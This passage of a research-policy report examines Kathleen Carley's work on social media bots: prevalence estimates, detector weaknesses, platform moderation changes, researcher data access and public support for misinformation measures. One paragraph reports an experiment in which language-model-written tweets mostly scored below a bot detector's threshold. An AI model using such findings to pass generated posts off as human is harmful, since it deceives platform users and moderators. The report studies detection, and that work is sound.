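| Users discussing seven events, 2018–2021 | About 20% on average | Ng and Carley |

Some of the variation is to be expected, because people who spread fake stories are a much narrower group than people who discuss a film, and Ng and Carley say that bots gather around elections and other political disputes. The figure also depends on whether one counts accounts or tweets. The NPR headline was about accounts, but van Terheyden, in *Shall We Play a Game*, a write-up of a podcast interview with Carley, restated the coronavirus figure as 45% of Twitter *content*, or about 225,000 tweets a day. A bot that posts constantly makes up a larger share of tweets than of accounts.

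Ng and Carley used a threshold of 0.7 but noted that many studies use 0.5, which labels more accounts as bots. A difference in threshold may help to explain why the 2020 figure for the coronavirus and reopen America conversations was "nearly half", while no event in the 2025 dataset, which includes both conversations, exceeded 43%. If the 2025 study's overall figure of 21.9% is a simple average of its seven events, the six other than the US elections averaged about 18%. The 2020 figure may therefore have reflected a particular sample, period or threshold, and it's best not to quote it as a general fact about either conversation.

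Ng and Carley describe their 20% as consistent with Musk's estimate when he was buying Twitter in 2022. The match is weaker support than it seems because the two estimates measure different things. Musk was disputing the company's statement that spam bots and other fake accounts made up under 5% of its users, as the journalist Mathew Ingram explained. Ng and Carley counted automated accounts of every kind, including useful ones, among users tweeting about seven events. Cyabra also estimated roughly 20%, but for accounts that interacted with five of Musk's posts, according to GZERO's *Musk promised to rid X of bots, but they love his tweets*.

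Carley told CNN at the time that the number of bots mattered less than "how active are they and what are they active about".

### Can software recognise a bot?

All of these counts assume that a detector can tell bots from people. Columbia Journalism Review's *Musk's Twitter bid and the bot complication* points out that some people behave like bots because they are obsessed with a political cause or are trying to make money. Many accounts are also only partly automated, so a yes-or-no label fits them badly. Beskow and Carley described a spectrum of automation that includes accounts where a person writes the subtle replies and software does the repetitive work.

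Carley has acknowledged weaknesses in bot detectors. In November 2020 she explained that detectors often disagree because their makers trained them differently, which leaves the final decision to the analyst. She added that bots were evolving faster than the tools for finding them. In 2024 she told Scientific American that her team's programs for identifying AI bots were imperfect and that the team would have to redo each one completely for another platform. Ng and Carley later found that bots differed from humans in similar ways on Twitter and Telegram, but they compared only wording and emotion because the platforms' other data didn't match.

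Ng and Carley are more confident about detection in their 2025 paper. They note that BotHunter again classed 20% of users as bots in data from 2023 to 2025, and they take this as a sign that BotHunter still works. The steady percentage is poor evidence of that, because a detector that missed many new bots and mislabelled more people could produce the same total.

The study's comparisons have a related weakness. It classifies accounts as bots if BotHunter scored them above 0.7, and detectors of this kind learn from users' profiles and behaviour. The finding that bots tweet more often than humans may therefore partly reflect the patterns BotHunter used to sort them. Checking a sample of accounts whose operators were already known would be a better test.

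In a small experiment in the same paper, Ng and Carley had three openly available language models write 20 tweets each about the coronavirus and ran BotHunter on them. The average score was 0.69, just below the study's threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so many of the tweets would have passed as human. The models were small, and newer models write better. Detectors can also examine an account's connections and habits, which are harder to disguise than its prose. Carley had warned about this combination in Scientific American, where she said the danger was "bots plus generative AI" rather than generative AI alone.

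Zeve Sanderson of New York University, interviewed for the same article, thought the platforms would have to identify such accounts. They can see technical data about each account that outside researchers rarely get.

### What X and Meta do now

The largest platforms have moved away from some of the measures Carley criticised. After buying Twitter, Musk cut back content moderation and laid off thousands of employees. In November 2024, X told Reuters that Community Notes helped people identify misleading posts better than traditional warning flags did.

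On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, announced that it would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States and adopt a similar system of notes (Lacourt, *Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*, 2025). Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that "too much harmless content gets censored". According to CBS News, the fact-checkers replied that they had never removed anything, because Meta always made the final decision. In April Kaplan announced that the American programme would be "officially over" within days (The Blaze, *Meta officially ending 'fact-checking'*, 2025).

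Notes address two of Carley's objections to bans. The post stays up, so its author has less reason to take it to another platform, and a mistaken note does less damage than a mistaken removal. Notes also preserve human judgement, since human raters decide which ones appear even when AI has written them. Raters who usually disagree must both find a note helpful before it appears, which should make it harder for bots on one side to get a note shown. But Carley described bots on both sides of the reopen America campaign, and an operator who could pass off such accounts as raters might be able to fake the disagreement as well.

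A note can't deal with a network of accounts, so platforms still need rules about bots and a way to enforce them. Enforcement has been poor. In *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues found that none of eight major platforms stopped the researchers' AI-run test accounts. Platforms also have a financial reason to enforce their rules slowly. Beskow and Carley linked the fall in Twitter's and Facebook's share prices in August 2018 to slow growth while the companies were purging accounts that spread fake news.

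In February 2026 Nikita Bier of X announced more detection of automation and spam but said the company aimed to "support legitimate use-cases of agents", in a post cited in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026). Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks for people, which can include posting. Once ordinary users have agents posting for them, knowing that an account is automated does little to help a moderator decide whether to remove it. The moderator mainly has to separate good automation from bad, a task that Ng and Carley call differentiating and for which they have not yet written a rubric.

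## Data for researchers and the role of government

Platforms hold most of the data researchers need to find out whether a banned story moves to another platform. In her June 2019 slides, Carley listed the problems she saw with this arrangement. Her research and her company's software depend on such data, so she has a stake in the matter, but other researchers have since made similar complaints.

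### Why platform data fall short

Carley wrote in November 2020 that Twitter often drew attention to YouTube videos and to stories from blogs or Facebook. If a false story starts on Facebook, becomes a YouTube video and finds most of its viewers through tweets, a researcher needs records from all three companies to trace it. Each problem on Carley's slide can keep the researcher from tracing the full route.

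Carley's first complaint was that "providers dictate who can do what kind of science". If Facebook refuses a researcher access to its data, a story that started there will seem to begin on YouTube, and the researcher may blame the wrong person for it.

Companies also often release only a sample of their data, with biases that nobody has measured. This especially hinders research that tracks posts across platforms, because the researcher needs both the original post and its copy. If two platforms each released a random 1% of posts, the chance of having both would be one in 10,000. Real samples may not be random, so scaling up the counts won't correct for the missing posts.

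Platforms don't necessarily preserve data, which Carley thought made studies difficult or impossible to repeat. The posts of banned accounts may disappear first, although they are often the most important. Limits on sharing add to the problem, since one group may hold the tweets and another the Facebook posts, with neither allowed to share its data. Companies also change what they store, so an apparent surge in activity may only reflect a change in record-keeping.

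Carley's last complaint was that researchers often cannot collect the data needed to answer a policy question. For example, her own claim that bans push disinformation elsewhere is hard to test because researchers would have to start collecting posts from several platforms before they knew a ban was coming.

These gaps weaken Carley's theory as well as her evidence. In November 2020 she wrote that her group had tested its BEND measures on Twitter data, and a month later she said the method still needed extending to other platforms. Her 2019 slides named ten platforms that a Russian campaign had used. Twitter, Facebook and Instagram were the core, and she called disinformation on the other seven, including YouTube, Reddit and Gab, "largely unexplored".

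### The end of free Twitter data

Researchers relied on Twitter partly because it gave them generous access to data. Its API had been mostly free to them for more than a decade, according to Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023). Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter* explains that they could collect millions of tweets a day.

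On 2 February 2023 Twitter announced that it would start charging for access to its API. Musk had long wanted to get rid of "bot armies", and charges make bots more expensive to run. Michigan Public (2023) reported that he soon promised free access for bots "providing good content" but made no exception for researchers, so the charges also hurt the people who study bots.

The IDeaS Center dates Carley's interview with the news site Grid to the same day and says it was about how the charges "could kill Twitter as we know it". That phrase is the centre's summary, not a quotation from her. The centre also lists a French article from January 2023, "New Twitter Rules Worry Researchers", which quoted her. It appeared before Twitter announced the charges, so it does not show what she thought of them.

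The new prices for Twitter data made large studies unaffordable. A $100 subscription provided 10,000 tweets a month, and full commercial access cost between $42,000 and $210,000 a month. At the $100 subscription's rate, the 5 billion tweets in Ng and Carley's 2025 bot study would have cost $50 million.

In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) counted 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number published each year grew by a median of 25% annually until 2023, then fell by 13% after Twitter began charging for data access. Other factors, such as the end of the rush of pandemic research, may have contributed to the drop. But the drop may understate the loss, because much of the work published in 2024 probably used tweets collected earlier. Ng and Carley's 2025 study, for example, relied mainly on tweets from 2018 to 2021.

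One substitute is synthetic data. The IDeaS Center's training event in March 2025 was its first to use only synthetic posts, created at Carnegie Mellon. Such posts are useful for teaching analysts a method, but they can't reveal a tactic that their designers hadn't thought of.

### What researchers can get in 2026

Access has narrowed elsewhere too. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, argues that governments are imposing safety measures on platforms while researchers lose the means to check whether the measures work. She is an advocate who works for a British taskforce on data access, but her point is strong, and it applies equally to the bot rules that Ng and Carley want to test.

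Researchers also risk lawsuits. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had documented hate speech on the platform. Several researchers in a survey discussed by Columbia Journalism Review wanted regulation to guarantee data access and protect them from litigation.

The European Union has gone furthest towards this. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act requires "very large" platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU (about a tenth of the population), to give researchers data. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the data researcher Katrin Weller considers Article 40 helpful but not a perfect solution. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added Reddit to the list of very large platforms in August 2026. That should give researchers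 data from one of the seven platforms that Carley called largely unexplored.

Enforcement has been slow. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for meeting its duties on transparency and researchers' access, and gave the company until January 2027 to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

The law also never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Such data may be nearly useless for Carley's purposes, because build and bridge moves consist of links between accounts, and a daily count of posts about a protest doesn't record which accounts mentioned each other.

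Two other limits of Article 40 matter for her work. It grants access only for studying systemic risks to the EU, so an American study of American protests would not obviously qualify. It also excludes small platforms such as Gab, although Johnson's map suggests that hateful groups are more likely to start and last there.

There is a reasonable case for some restrictions, because a record of who talks to whom about politics could help a government find its critics, and removing names from a network doesn't always hide who is in it. Vetting researchers is better than giving access to everyone or to no one, though someone still has to decide who can study what.

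### What she wants governments to do

At the October 2020 panel on state and local government, Carley said officials might want a social cybersecurity team to watch for harmful disinformation, respond to it and limit its local damage, Mattera reported. In her December essay, she wrote more generally that groups should maintain such teams, and that doing so would change how they operate.

At the same panel, Daniel Castro described a rumour that had spread in Colorado that summer. People shared genuine pictures of red and blue ballots and said the colours let officials identify a voter's party and mishandle the ballot. A local team could have noticed the rumour and explained the colours. Castro advised officials to correct the record quickly and to work with local journalists, whom residents may trust more than the government.

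Carley told the panel that most elections and natural disasters produce between seven and 100 disinformation campaigns, while the pandemic had produced thousands. A county might be able to answer seven campaigns, but it would have to choose among thousands, and residents could reasonably suspect that its choices were political. The proposal is sensible but untested, since Carley offered no example of a team that had reduced the harm from a campaign.

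The whole panel agreed that governments could fund research. In her own writing that autumn, Carley put more weight on coordination. She had identified 1,437 papers on social cybersecurity published up to 2019, spread over 43 disciplines, and said that researchers often didn't know about colleagues at their own university. She credited the Defense Department's Minerva programme and the Knight Foundation, both of which had also funded her work, with bringing people together.

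In December 2020 she added that the field needed "a true science advisory for the cyberinformation environment". She didn't say who would appoint its members or whether platforms would have to listen to them. A purely advisory body would avoid having officials decide what people may post. But without better access to data, its advice would rest on the same incomplete samples that Carley complained about in 2019.

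Public education is the least controversial of her proposals. In November 2020 she described education as part of governance and called for "scalable techniques for teaching critical thinking for social media". The inoculation videos had little effect on what people shared, so a government should test such a programme carefully before paying for it nationwide.

Carley is much less definite about law. In the same paper she treated governance as an open research area and asked what policies and laws would let people use the internet without fear of undue influence. In the December essay she expressed doubt about a policy against tweets that only imply falsehoods, though she was sure that such tweets had stirred up groups and led to protests and violence. A law against such tweets would need a court or regulator to decide what a post implied, and a writer could often deny having meant it.

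### The 2019 military proposals

Beskow and Carley made a separate set of proposals in March 2019 in *Military Review*, a US Army journal. They wrote the article jointly and for military leaders, so it isn't a reliable guide to what Carley herself would propose for civilian government.

They wanted the military to educate its personnel directly, and society indirectly, about how information now spreads and how to check it. They expected foreign campaigns to try to make Americans distrust their armed forces, and warned that a distrusted institution would be underfunded and underused. They also said the Defense Department should find its role in an effort involving several agencies, but did not say which should lead.

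Beskow and Carley's most specific complaint was about APIs, which people use both to make bots and to find them. The rules on military access were very restrictive for some organisations and unclear for others. They asked for "agile policies" that would leave room for initiative, stay within the department's legal authority and protect the privacy of "well-intentioned individuals". This last condition is weaker than it sounds, because someone has to judge people's intentions before deciding whose privacy to protect.

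The article is about influence as well as defence. Beskow and Carley wanted the military to help promote American values abroad, including through "online interaction", and an API can allow a military unit to post messages as well as read them. Foreigners and Americans use the same platforms, so messages meant for one audience can easily reach the other.

### When monitoring becomes censorship

The main objection to government monitoring is that it can become censorship without a censorship law. If a government team reports a post it considers false, the platform, which the same government regulates, may treat the report as an order. Carley's description of a team that monitors and responds could cover this, but it could equally mean a team that only publishes corrections. Only publishing corrections is much safer, and it would have been enough for the Colorado rumour.

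Carley and Beskow wrote that government censorship "violates the freedom of speech espoused by these governments". They also pointed out that countries with free speech are more vulnerable to online manipulation, while North Korea is still largely immune to it.

But the same article blurs the line between research and censorship. Beskow and Carley gave Social Science One as an example of "third-party efforts to censor content", although it was a partnership that helped academics study social media data while protecting privacy. Critics who think disinformation research is a cover for censorship could quote the article's description in their favour.

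American courts haven't settled how far officials may go in their contacts with platforms. The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to federal officials' contacts in *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, and it did not decide whether the contacts had been unlawful.

The federal government has since dismantled much of the work that Carley's proposals would build on. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew its authority. President Trump signed an order against "federal censorship" on his first day back in office in January 2025. The following month, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency placed on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. In April, Secretary of State Marco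 Rubio closed the center's successor, which he accused of censoring Americans.

The federal government also cut research funding. In March 2025 the Defense Department announced that it was cancelling 91 social science studies, and it ended Minerva, the programme Carley had praised for connecting researchers. In April the National Science Foundation said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to infringe Americans' free speech, and it terminated grants.

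These closures prevent the offices from pressing platforms to remove lawful posts, but they also end work that didn't involve removing posts, such as tracing foreign campaigns. States and cities can still set up the teams Carley described in 2020, though they will have less federal help recognising foreign operations.

### What the public will accept

In *Public Support for Misinformation Interventions Depends On Perceived Fairness, Effectiveness, and Intrusiveness*, King, Phillips and Carley (2026) asked what Americans think of measures against misinformation. The sample was the same 1,010 social media users as in their 2025 study of how people respond to misinformation. The researchers told each participant, at random, that either the government or the platforms would act. Each participant then rated eight of ten measures, chosen at random, on five-point scales for support, fairness, effectiveness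 and intrusiveness.

The ten measures were:

- permanently banning repeat offenders
- removing false posts
- making false posts less prominent
- briefly delaying users who try to post something they have barely looked at
- fact-checking all advertisements
- notifying users who have posted misinformation
- publicly labelling false posts
- investing in media literacy
- investing in local media
- releasing data or internal research to the public and outside researchers

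People preferred measures that gave them information, such as notices and labels, to those that removed posts or accounts. The brief delay was the least popular by a large margin, although Facebook and X already use it. Many people thought permanent bans would work fairly well but still didn't support them.

Fairness had the strongest association with support. The figures below are the researchers' statistical model estimates of the change in support, on the five-point scale, associated with a one-point rise in each rating.

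| Rating | When platforms act | When the government acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | +0.62 | +0.54 |
| Effectiveness | +0.30 | +0.38 |
| Intrusiveness | −0.07 | −0.10 |

Fairness matters most to people whether a platform or the government acts, but they put somewhat more weight on it when a platform acts, and on effectiveness and intrusiveness when the government does.

Overall, people supported measures more when platforms carried them out, and rated platform action as fairer, more effective and less intrusive. After adjustment for those three ratings, the direct difference in support between government and platforms almost disappeared (0.02 points, not statistically significant). This suggests that people object more to what they expect government action to be like than to government itself. However, the overall comparison seems to treat each person's eight ratings as independent, which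 would make the difference look more certain than it is. For most individual measures, it made no clear difference who acted.

The result on data release bears directly on Carley's complaints from 2019. Data release ranked near the middle of the ten measures for support. People found it clearly more intrusive when the government required it than when platforms did it themselves. They also supported the government version slightly less, but that difference did not meet the strict statistical threshold set for 44 tests. A law like Europe's might therefore meet some resistance in the United States, and its supporters would do well to explain how it protects users' privacy. People supported media literacy about equally whoever paid for it.

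Democrats supported the measures more than Republicans and independents did, and they were less bothered by government involvement. The sample contained 471 Democrats and only 236 Republicans, which affects the averages. King and colleagues recruited a convenience sample through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they warn against generalising too freely from it. They collected the answers in the summer of 2024, before the federal closures and Meta's decision to drop its American fact-checkers.

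The survey can't establish that seeing a measure as fair causes people to support it, because people who already like a measure may call it fair for that reason. Public support also doesn't show that a measure works. King and colleagues cite research from other policy areas in which the public preferred measures that inform people over stricter ones, even though providing information was often less effective.

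For most measures in the survey, "government" meant a law requiring platforms to act. The survey had no question about a team of officials who monitor posts and respond to them, the government role Carley has described most concretely.
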